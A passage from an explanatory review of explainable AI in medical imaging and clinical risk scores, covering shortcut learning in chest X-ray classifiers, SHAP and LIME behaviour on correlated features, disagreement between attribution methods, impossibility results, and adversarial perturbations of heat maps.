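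DeGrave and colleagues assembled their training data the way earlier groups had. The positive images were 408 radiographs from a public collection drawn from scientific papers and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. They call this near worst-case confounding. Since every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, any consistent difference between the sources separates the two classes perfectly, and a network can score well without learning anything about the disease.

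The networks did well on new images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images showed a similar drop on images from the original two sources, although their positive and negative training images came from the same region. Simpler networks did not narrow the gap, and it remained when the researchers counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* reports a steeper fall, with precision of at least 0.94 within each dataset and at most 0.61 across datasets.

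According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers looked for specific shortcuts only after they had seen this drop. They used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that compares the radiograph with many reference images instead of a single blank one. The attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\phi_i(x) = E_{x',\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

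where $x$ is the radiograph, $x'$ is a randomly chosen COVID-negative training image and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The heatmaps highlighted parts of the lungs, but much of the highlighting was on laterality markers, the letters used to label left and right, and on arrows that appeared only in the images from papers and websites. Other maps highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The diaphragm is a less obvious shortcut than an arrow. The researchers attribute its highlighting to differences between the sources in how patients were positioned and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back.

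To check these readings, they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph, and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The classifier's log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to appear in positive images, raised the log-odds by 6.57. Few of the random patches had as large an effect. These figures come from individual radiographs, so they don't show how often the effect is this large.

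The edits are the best evidence that the networks used the markers, because they show how changing a marker affected the output. The external test had revealed a problem but not its cause. It can also miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. Networks recognised a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at other hospitals too, so if either also correlates with COVID-19 there, external accuracy stays high even when a network relies on that shortcut.

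DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanations should be a precondition for clinical use. Their study supports a narrower conclusion, because they already strongly suspected shortcuts when they made the maps. In a 2021 account by the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek adds that a model may seem to behave well on a few X-rays, with the problems becoming clear only over many.

### Artefacts planted in hand and knee radiographs

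A developer often has no such suspicion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting shortcuts. They trained networks to assign children's hand radiographs to one of five stages of development and to grade arthritis in knee radiographs. In some training sets, every image of one class, such as hands before puberty, carried an artefact, either a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

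To confirm that a network relied on the artefact, the researchers added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. With $j$ as the class that carried the artefact in training, the spurious score is

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + \text{artefact}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If adding the tag changes the network's prediction to "before puberty" for 90 of 100 such hand radiographs, the score is 0.9. The researchers classed networks scoring above 0.85 as faulty, and those scoring below 0.1 for every class and artefact as sound.

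They then compared heat maps by SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomization tests. For images with the artefact, the standard was a map that marks the artefact and nothing else. For images without it, they compared the faulty network's map with the sound network's. The results for hands were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
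| Tagged image, faulty network, against the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged image, sound network, against the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blurred image, network that relies on blur, against the blurred area alone | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Untagged image, faulty against sound network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and only somewhat less when the network ignored it. On knee radiographs, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.48 for the one that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test whether the network uses it, as DeGrave's group did, but not proof that it does.

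None of the methods marked the blurred area well. The exact figures may be unreliable, because an appendix to the paper gives different values, between 0.49 and 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison on hands, without explanation.

The untagged images simulate the situation of a developer who does not know to inspect tagged ones. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the faulty network's maps look like the sound network's, the developer cannot use them to detect the fault. That clearly applies to guided backpropagation. The other three methods scored below 0.4, which the researchers classify as weak similarity, so their maps did differ. But Arun and colleagues found differences at least as large between two properly trained pneumothorax networks, and a developer with a single network has no sound version to compare it with.

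The study also tested two kinds of explanation other than heat maps. One of them, TCAV, measures how sensitive the score for a class is to a concept, which is a feature the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they supplied only anatomical concepts such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. But TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

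The other method ranks training images by their influence on the network's error for a given image. When that image was a tagged hand, more tagged hands ranked near the top if the network was faulty, but users would see this only if they chose a tagged hand to test. A common quality check measures how many of the top-ranked images belong to the same class as the test image. It was misleading because faulty networks did better on it than sound ones.

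### Users with and without a warning

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

Participants given neither a warning nor an explanation gave the faulty model a median rating of 4. Each of the three kinds of explanation (SmoothGrad, TCAV or influential training images) lowered this to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound model still got 4, so the explanations made some difference to unwarned users. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an undecided developer may well release the model. Among warned participants, only the TCAV group's median rating for the faulty model fell below 3, to 2.

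None of the participants judged a radiograph, and about a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. Specialists might do better, although the comparison of maps for tagged images suggests that heat maps would give them little useful information.

### Which methods find an artefact in a chest X-ray

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) judged some methods more favourably in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart in CheXpert chest X-rays, and added an artefact to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The artefact was a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting strip that hid part of the lower image. The test images contained the same artefact in the same proportion, so the networks' AUROC rose with that proportion and came close to 1 at 100%.

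The researchers used five post-hoc methods to explain a standard network, ResNet50: guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates altered versions of the radiograph. For comparison, they used Attri-Net, an inherently interpretable network. For each disease, Attri-Net uses a generator of counterfactual images to draw a map, then feeds that map to a simple regression that makes the diagnosis. The map is therefore part of the calculation, though the generator remains a black box.

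Sun and colleagues scored the maps in two ways. Confounder sensitivity is the share of the artefact that a map marks strongly:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\text{artefact pixels among the hottest 10\% of the image}}{\text{all artefact pixels}}$$

One measure should be 0 for a network trained on clean images and rise with contamination. The other is the correlation between a radiograph's maps with and without the artefact. It should fall as the network relies more on the artefact, because a changed diagnosis should come with a changed map. Both measures used only images for which the artefact reversed the network's diagnosis.

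SHAP was the best of the post-hoc methods. It detected the tag extremely well but had trouble with the bright lines, since it assigns heat to whole patches of the image, which are likely to contain a small tag but fit a long thin line badly. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results and was the only method to mark the lines in a form that people could read. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided backpropagation tends to mark edges, including the sharp edges of a tag, and its sensitivity was much the same whether or not the training data contained the artefact. This is consistent with its high score for sound networks in the hand study.

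The success of Attri-Net is some evidence for Rudin's view that inherently interpretable models are safer than black-box models with post-hoc explanations. This evidence comes from the group that developed the network in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals* (2023), so independent tests would be more convincing.

Sun's study does not contradict Adebayo's either. Calculating sensitivity requires knowing which pixels belong to the artefact, and calculating the correlation requires removing it. Sun's group therefore measured whether a method responds to a known, localized artefact. Their advice to use SHAP on black-box networks is good for a developer who already suspects an artefact. They did not test whether a person would have noticed the artefact unprompted, and they name experiments with human users as future work.

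A later paper on the same network, *Attri-Net* (2024), comes closer to helping an unprompted user. Besides a map for each patient, the network provides a typical map for each disease. After the researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to images of enlarged hearts, the text was clearly legible in the typical map for that disease. It also appeared faintly in the map for edema, which often accompanies an enlarged heart. A developer could see this without knowing which patients to look at. The typical map probably works best for artefacts that are always in the same place, since one that moves from patient to patient would show up only as a blur.

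### A collapsed lung and its drain

A shortcut can also overlap the disease on the radiograph, as a chest drain may in a patient with pneumothorax. Consider two hypothetical networks whose scores depend on a sign of lung collapse and on a drain, both in the same cell of a Grad-CAM grid. Network A adds 4 points for the collapse and none for the drain, while network B adds 1 for the collapse and 3 for the drain. Both classify the image as pneumothorax when the score is above 2.

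| Patient | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with drain | 4 | 4 |
| Collapsed lung without drain | 4 | 1 |
| Lung re-expanded, drain still in place | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For the treated patient, both networks' maps show the same heat in the same cell, where a radiologist expects it. Network B misses the untreated patient, who needs the diagnosis most. Her map doesn't reveal the fault either, because the colour scaling makes the cell look just as hot with a heat of 1 as with a heat of 4. Only the patient with a drain and a healthy lung would reveal the fault, and only if someone thought to check his case.

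Comparing a classifier's performance on patients with and without chest drains can reveal that it relies on the drains. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) made this comparison with real classifiers on the CheXpert and NIH collections, and they performed worse when the test excluded images with drains. The comparison needs no explanation method, but someone must first suspect this shortcut and record which patients have drains.

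### Shortcuts that are everywhere in the image

Blur, contrast and scanner characteristics affect the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for hip fractures that relied on scanner type. A heat map is badly suited to showing that a network relies on such features, because it divides the score among the pixels.

Suppose that a radiograph has 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, and that a heat map divides each contribution to the classifier's score evenly among the pixels involved. The scanner's overall brightness adds 5 points to the score, and a patch of diseased lung covering 1,000 pixels adds 1 point. Every pixel receives 5 / 50,176, or about 0.0001, for the scanner, and each pixel in the patch receives another 0.001 for the disease. The map therefore highlights the lung patch, which looks about eleven times as hot as its surroundings, although five sixths of the score came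 from the scanner. If a hospital tag of 500 pixels had added the 5 points instead, each of its pixels would have received 0.01, and the tag would have been the hottest area on the map.

Blur is even harder to explain because it is a relation between neighbouring pixels. Like the sepia tone that LIME cannot explain, it is not a property of any single pixel.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used information theory to measure how much explanations reveal about a network's dependence on an artefact. It found that they often contain a good deal of this information, but in a form that people cannot perceive. A program might therefore detect a dependence that a reader misses, though the researchers developed the method with artificial artefacts and knew which networks were faulty.

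Researchers can also look for diffuse shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one property, such as sharpness. If such a "detective" can separate a collection's COVID-positive images from its negative ones, that property is available as a shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that screens large collections before training and suggests images for people to review. These checks show which shortcuts a network could learn, but not whether a particular network has learned them, and each detective finds only the property it was built for.

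### Generated counterfactual images

Counterfactual explanations can also be altered radiographs, which address two weaknesses of heat maps. They can show a change to the whole image, and they show what changes as well as where.

DeGrave and colleagues generated such images with CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate between two sets of pictures. One network, $G$, learns to make COVID-negative radiographs look positive, and the other, $F$, does the opposite. Training also requires that $F(G(x)) \approx x$, so that a radiograph translated there and back resembles the original and the patient's anatomy stays roughly the same. The translated images had denser lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also had different markers and brightness at the borders.

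CycleGAN learns from the two sets of images and never uses the classifier. It would produce the same pictures for networks A and B in the drain example, and would probably add or remove the collapse and the drain together, since both distinguish the two groups of patients. DeGrave's group partly addressed this by running the translated images through their classifiers, whose outputs reliably changed. The classifiers must therefore have used some of what CycleGAN had changed, but the researchers had to swap the markers by hand to learn whether the lungs or the markers mattered.

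A generator guided by the classifier avoids this problem in principle. If it is optimized to lower network B's score with the smallest possible change, it should erase the drain and leave the collapsed lung. In practice, the generator must also be able to draw the relevant feature. Gifsplanation, a method of this kind, did not mark the bright lines legibly in Sun's comparison.

*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) presents DiffChest, which generates radiographs to show what a model associates with a disease. If a generated image of pneumonia also contains a catheter, the model may have learned to detect the catheter. Three radiologists annotated confounders in the original data so that the researchers could check whether it contained the associations seen in the generated images. This is a sensible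 check on the data, but measuring how much a diagnosis depends on the catheter would require testing the model on the patient's actual radiograph with only the catheter removed.

Counterfactual images thus help more with overlap than with unknown shortcuts. A reader can see a drain disappear from a lung that stays collapsed, but may miss a slightly sharper background or take it for a flaw of the generator. Schirris and colleagues suggest a useful exercise for their sliding-window tool, in which users try to explain a model without being told its task. The same exercise would be a fair test of generated images, with a planted blur as the hard case.

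### Training a network to look in the right place

Finding a shortcut does not remove it. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, therefore use heat maps during training. They minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diagnosis}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{map}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong diagnoses and the second penalises Grad-CAM maps that do not match the boxes radiologists have drawn around the disease. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the map counts. Across seven findings on chest X-rays, the maps agreed better with the boxes while accuracy stayed comparable.

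This may discourage a network from using a tag in the corner. However, the better maps are not independent evidence that it has stopped using the tag, because training optimised the maps themselves. The boxes are also coarse and include a lot of normal tissue. If a chest drain runs through the box around a collapsed lung, a network can avoid the penalty by relying on the drain instead of the collapse.

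## Explaining risk scores built on patient records

A risk score built on patient records has named inputs, so a list of feature scores can attribute a high risk to the patient's weight rather than to a place in an image. However, the entries in a record tend to be correlated, which makes it hard to divide the risk among them.

### Warnings of low blood oxygen during surgery

A pulse oximeter shows when a patient's blood oxygen has dropped during surgery, but it can't predict the drop. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) built a system called Prescience to give earlier warnings, which they describe in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. They used records of 53,126 operations at two hospitals and defined hypoxaemia (low blood oxygen) as an oxygen saturation of 92% or less.

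One model estimates before the operation whether hypoxaemia will occur at any point during it. Another runs during the operation and uses 3,905 features, such as drug doses, ventilator settings and recent vital signs, to estimate whether hypoxaemia will occur in the next five minutes. The second model is a black box because it adds up the outputs of 1,242 decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

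The display gives the risk as a multiple of the typical odds and breaks it down with Shapley values. Features that raise the risk are purple and those that lower it are green. In one example the patient's odds are 2.4 times the typical odds:

$$0.75 \times 1.4 \times 1.9 \times 1.2 \approx 2.4$$

A normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, a low tidal volume (the amount of air per breath) by 1.4, a high body mass index by 1.9, and everything else by 1.2. These effects multiply because the software computes them as amounts added to the logarithm of the odds.

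To test the system, five anaesthetists judged recorded operations on a website. Each had Prescience's help for about half of the cases and only the patient data for the rest. Their AUROC, averaged over the five, was as follows:

| Task | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

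Prescience clearly improved the anaesthetists' predictions, but the experiment cannot show that the explanations were responsible, because nobody saw the risk figure without them. An anaesthetist who ignored the explanations and copied the figure would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, better than the group did with Prescience's help. Lundberg and colleagues observe that when the anaesthetists disagreed with the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations may have led them to accept good estimates, or given them reasons to reject some.

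Lundberg and colleagues also estimate that American anaesthetists could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes of hypoxaemia a year with Prescience. This assumes that they currently anticipate 15% of episodes and that the system would double that share. The test left out borderline cases, which made it easier than real surgery in one respect. Hypoxaemia also followed about a third of the moments shown from during operations, far more than in practice, so the test did not measure how many false alarms an anaesthetist would face. The researchers called for trials during live operations.

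Averaged over many patients, the feature scores showed the developers that the model used before surgery relied heavily on which hospital the patient was in. One of the two hospitals was a major trauma centre, whose patients were more prone to hypoxaemia. A third hospital would want to know about this reliance before adopting the model. Four anaesthetists had listed the risk factors they considered most important, and their ranking broadly matched the model's, except that they put lung disease and asthma near the top and the model hardly used them. The broad match makes the scores plausible, but it does not show that they are faithful to the model. The hospitals' records captured lung disease and asthma poorly, so a low score can reflect bad data rather than a small medical risk.

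The University of Washington's 2018 news item *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* reported that the team planned to refine the system further before hospitals could use it in operating rooms. SHAP has since become the dominant method for explaining prediction models in anaesthesia, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), a review of literature up to March 2026. The review also found that there is still no standard way to evaluate such explanations, and that the models remain largely unused at the bedside even though they outperform conventional risk scores. SHAP's popularity among researchers is therefore weak evidence that its displays help clinicians.

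### Two SHAP answers for one patient

Prescience's data include the heart rate twice, once from the electrocardiogram and once from the pulse oximeter. The two readings should nearly always agree. If the model uses only one, it is unclear whether an explanation should give the other any credit.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) reduces this problem to two yes-or-no inputs. Suppose that two tests always agree and that half of all patients are positive on both. The model returns 1 if the first test is positive and 0 if it is negative, and never uses the second. For a patient who is positive on both, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two tests.

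To do this, it needs the model's expected output when only some of the results are known. One version fills in a missing result from patients in general, which breaks the correlation between the tests. The other fills it in from patients who share the known result, which keeps the correlation:

| Results known | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
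| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First test only | 1 | 1 |
| Second test only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only when the second test alone is known. If the software treats the tests as independent, a positive second test leaves the first equally likely to be positive or negative, so the expected output stays at 0.5. The first test then adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, whichever is revealed first, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.

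If the software keeps the correlation, a positive second test means the first must be positive too, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever test the software considers first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each test gets the average, 0.25.

*Interventional* SHAP breaks the correlation and *conditional* SHAP keeps it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the interventional version measures how the output would change if someone overwrote one input and left the others alone, while the conditional version measures how much observing a result changes the output one should expect. Overwriting the second test does not change this model's output, but a doctor who learns that the test is positive can predict the output with certainty. Both explanations are correct, and the two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

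Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional version because the conditional one can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. This matters to a developer checking whether a model relies on an unreliable test. Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP keeps correlations between features, but they approximated it by breaking them because the exact calculation is difficult. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation right and the definition wrong. Prescience also breaks correlations, since it fills gaps with values from 20 typical records that summarise the whole dataset.

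*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also reports the opposite view from Aas, Jullum and Løland, who object that interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that never occur in the data, which can produce implausibly large scores for correlated features. In the example, it runs the model on patients with one positive and one negative test. There are no such patients, so nothing in training ensures sensible predictions for them.

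Suppose that the first test is $x_1$ and the second is $x_2$, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and that a second model computes

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The bracket is zero for every real patient, so this model gives them all the same output as the first model. But for a patient who is positive on both tests, interventional SHAP gives the first test a score of 2 and the second a score of −1.5. These scores correctly describe how the formula uses its inputs, but a doctor would see two large opposing effects that never occur in patients. Conditional SHAP gives each test 0.25, as before. It depends only on the outputs for patients who can exist, so its scores cannot be used to distinguish the two models.

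Software can easily create impossible patients from real records. For their model of hospital readmission, Chang and colleagues used cut-offs to turn numerical features into yes-or-no inputs, so a count of past diagnoses might become "at least one" and "at least three". Software that fills in these inputs independently can create a patient with at least three diagnoses but not at least one.

### From the model's inputs to the patient

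Neither version of SHAP shows what would happen if the patient were treated. Janzing and colleagues stress that interventional SHAP treats the model's inputs as causes of its output and does not describe causes in the real world.

Suppose the two tests are blood markers of an infection and the model predicts death. One drug lowers the first marker without treating the infection. The model's output falls from 1 to 0, but the patient is in as much danger as before. An antibiotic that cures the infection also brings the output to 0, and the patient is then out of danger. The SHAP values before treatment are the same in both cases, so they can't help a doctor choose between the drugs.

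A third version, *causal Shapley values*, uses knowledge of how the features influence each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines them by actively setting features to their values and counting both direct and indirect effects on the prediction. If an infection causes both features, setting the second does not change the first, and the shares are 0.5 and 0. If the second feature causes the first, as smoking can cause lung damage, setting the second also changes the first, and the shares become 0.25 and 0.25. These shares are closer to what a doctor wants to know, but someone has to supply the correct causal diagram. They still explain the model's prediction, which may differ from what happens to the patient.

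Readers of Prescience's risk scores can easily mistake a sign of danger for its cause. The predicted risk rises when the patient is breathing gas with little oxygen, but it also rises at high oxygen levels. Lundberg and colleagues think the second rise may be due to residual confounding. A likely reason is that anaesthetists give more oxygen to patients who are already in difficulty. Someone who took the score as advice would therefore turn the oxygen down for patients who may need it.

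The anaesthetists' own actions also affect the predictions in another way. If they usually step in when a certain danger appears, the records show few bad outcomes after it, and the model may learn that the danger is harmless. Lundberg and colleagues warn that their model predicts hypoxaemia under standard care, not what would happen if the anaesthetist did nothing. They hope the explanations will help anaesthetists notice when the risk figure reflects their own actions. That may work when the display names a drug, but the reader still has to work out whether the drug changed the patient's risk or was given in response to it.

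Even so, they suggest that a large portion of the predicted episodes may be preventable, because drugs and settings that the anaesthetist controls account for 20% of the model's prediction. This does not follow. In the infection example, a drug can change the first marker, which accounts for all of the interventional score, but changing it prevents nothing. Wang and colleagues similarly credit SHAP with identifying modifiable targets during surgery. These targets are good candidates for a trial, but feature scores alone do not justify acting on them.

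### How far LIME looks

The width $\sigma$ in LIME's formula controls how different from the patient the altered copies may be.

The invented risk score used earlier against Rudin's dilemma stays at 5% up to a blood pressure of 140 and then rises by one percentage point for each further point of pressure. Take a patient at 135. To keep the arithmetic simple, use five evenly spaced copies, weight them equally and fit a straight line:

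| Range of the copies | Risk scores of the five copies | Slope of the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 131 to 139 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| 115 to 155 | 5, 5, 5, 10, 20 | 0.35 |
| 95 to 175 | 5, 5, 5, 20, 40 | 0.425 |

The narrowest fit gives blood pressure no effect on this patient's risk, while the widest adds 0.425 percentage points of risk for each additional point of pressure. The narrowest fit is right for small changes but does not show that the risk begins to climb only five points higher. The widest fit includes the climb but wrongly implies that lowering the pressure would help. No width is correct for every purpose, and a doctor who sees only the finished list does not know which one the software used.

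Random sampling also makes explanations vary. Suppose that LIME draws only three copies from the middle range. If they fall at 115, 125 and 135, the slope is 0, and if they fall at 135, 145 and 155, it is 0.75. Two runs of LIME could therefore give different explanations of the same prediction. Drawing thousands of copies largely removes this variation, but it does not help to choose the width.

### When the methods disagree

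A hospital that is unsure about one explanation might compare it with one from a second method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) first interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies. 22 of them almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most wanted the methods to agree on the most important features, their order and whether each feature raised or lowered the output. They did not care whether the numbers matched, since the methods use different scales.

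The researchers turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest compares the top $k$ features of two explanations, $T_a$ and $T_b$:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

If two methods each list five features and have three in common, their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Stricter measures count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign or both.

They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. None of the data were medical. Two datasets were tables, one about criminal defendants and one about loan applicants, and the others were news texts and everyday photographs. For a neural network that classified defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news texts, most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank. On photographs, LIME and Kernel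 SHAP agreed well when both scored large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement between methods, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stabilized, up to 3,000 for LIME on tabular data. Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. On the defendants' data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures sensitivity to a feature and the second measures the contribution of its current value, so their scores can differ even when both are calculated correctly.

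Disagreement tended to be greater when there were more features, and similar or greater when the model was more complex. Explanations of models built on patient records, which can have thousands of entries, may therefore disagree more, although the study did not test this. Chang and colleagues knew the coefficients of their regression model, so they could tell that SHAP was wrong about it. A hospital that gets two different explanations of a black box usually cannot tell which one is wrong.

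Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose by the method's reputation. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may not be the one more faithful to the model.

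The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolved such disagreements with arbitrary rules or had no method. The figure comes from 14 people, of whom seven relied on personal rules, five had no clear answer, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small for a precise percentage, though the figure fits the interviews.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods a goal of training, so developers can control how much disagreement they accept. This would spare users some confusion. But two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model's output would change if a feature changed, so developers would still need to test faithfulness.

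### What an attribution cannot reveal

Better software cannot remove all of these problems. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that users cannot reliably answer some questions about a model from SHAP values or integrated gradients, even if these are computed exactly and nobody has tampered with the model.

The proof concerns methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, that have two properties. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output for a set of reference cases. *Linearity* means that if the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

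The proof also assumes that the model could take many shapes, including ones made of several straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can. The feature must be able to vary around the patient's value, and some of the reference cases must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Most numerical entries in a patient record meet these conditions, but a yes-or-no entry does not because it has no range of values.

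Consider two invented models that predict risk from blood pressure alone. Half of the reference patients have a pressure of 120 and half have 160. The patient has 140, and between the points in the table the risk follows a straight line:

| Blood pressure | 120 | 135 | 140 | 145 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model A | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Risk in model B | 20% | 35% | 30% | 25% | 20% |

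Both models give this patient a risk of 30%, and both average 20% over the reference patients. Blood pressure is the only feature, so completeness requires that it get +10 in both models. A doctor therefore can't tell from the +10 which model she has, even though lowering the pressure by five points reduces the predicted risk in model A and raises it in model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two local behaviours a user might want to tell apart. Suppose the user guesses from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of recognising a falling model, and the specificity the lowest probability of recognising a rising one, over all the models that are possible. Then

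$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

A coin toss also reaches 1, since it is right half the time in either case. The same limit applies when the user wants to know whether the model responds to a feature at all, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

A study of clinical trials treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion did not affect the survival results. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that this inference is not valid in general, because a model can respond strongly, in either direction, to a feature whose Shapley value is zero.

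The theorem is about the worst case. It does not apply if the user knows enough about the model, for example that it is linear, to rule out the misleading shapes. It also does not show that SHAP values divide the output incorrectly. Because the theorem does not establish how often the problem occurs in trained models, the researchers tested neural networks on eight standard datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing. On simple tables, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better, since they focus on the model's behavior near the case. On images, none of the methods did much better than chance.

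Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead defining the question and then running the model many times on altered inputs. In the example, two runs, at 135 and 145, are enough to identify model A. Babic and colleagues' proposal to let doctors request answers for altered inputs would work the same way.

Lundberg and colleagues already did something similar for Prescience, varying one feature while keeping the others fixed, and found that the predicted risk rises as the tidal volume drops below 0.6 litres. This curve is more useful than the factor of 1.4 on the display to an anaesthetist deciding whether to adjust the ventilator, because it shows how the prediction would change. A trial would have to test whether the patient's oxygen would change in the same way.

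## Changing the heat map without changing the diagnosis

The weaknesses of heat maps and SHAP values described so far arise without any tampering. The critics' third objection is that someone could deliberately alter the input with an adversarial perturbation, such as a slight, computed change to the brightness of each pixel in a radiograph. Researchers first used such perturbations to make networks give wrong answers, and later found that they can also change the explanation while leaving the answer the same.

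*Revisiting the Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports two attacks on chest radiographs. One kept the diagnosis the same but moved the heat map to a place the researchers had chosen. The group had first described this effect in *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI* (2021). The other attack reversed the diagnosis but left the heat map much the same.

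### Moved maps and reversed diagnoses

Zhang's group trained two networks, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, on frontal radiographs from the CheXpert collection. The networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, edema, consolidation, pleural effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue). Their average AUROC on 202 test radiographs was 0.88.

The researchers attacked seven heat-map methods, six of which Arun and colleagues had also tested. The seventh multiplies the plain gradient by the image. To show that they could choose where the heat went, they tried to move it into a square in the top right corner of the image. They measured the similarity between maps by SSIM, on which identical maps score 1. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for ResNet-152 and the second for DenseNet-121:

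| Method | Diagnosis reversed: similarity to original map | Diagnosis kept: similarity to original map | Diagnosis kept: similarity to the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.78 / 0.77 | 0.46 / 0.47 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Gradient × image | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.74 / 0.89 |
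| Integrated gradients | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.93 / 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
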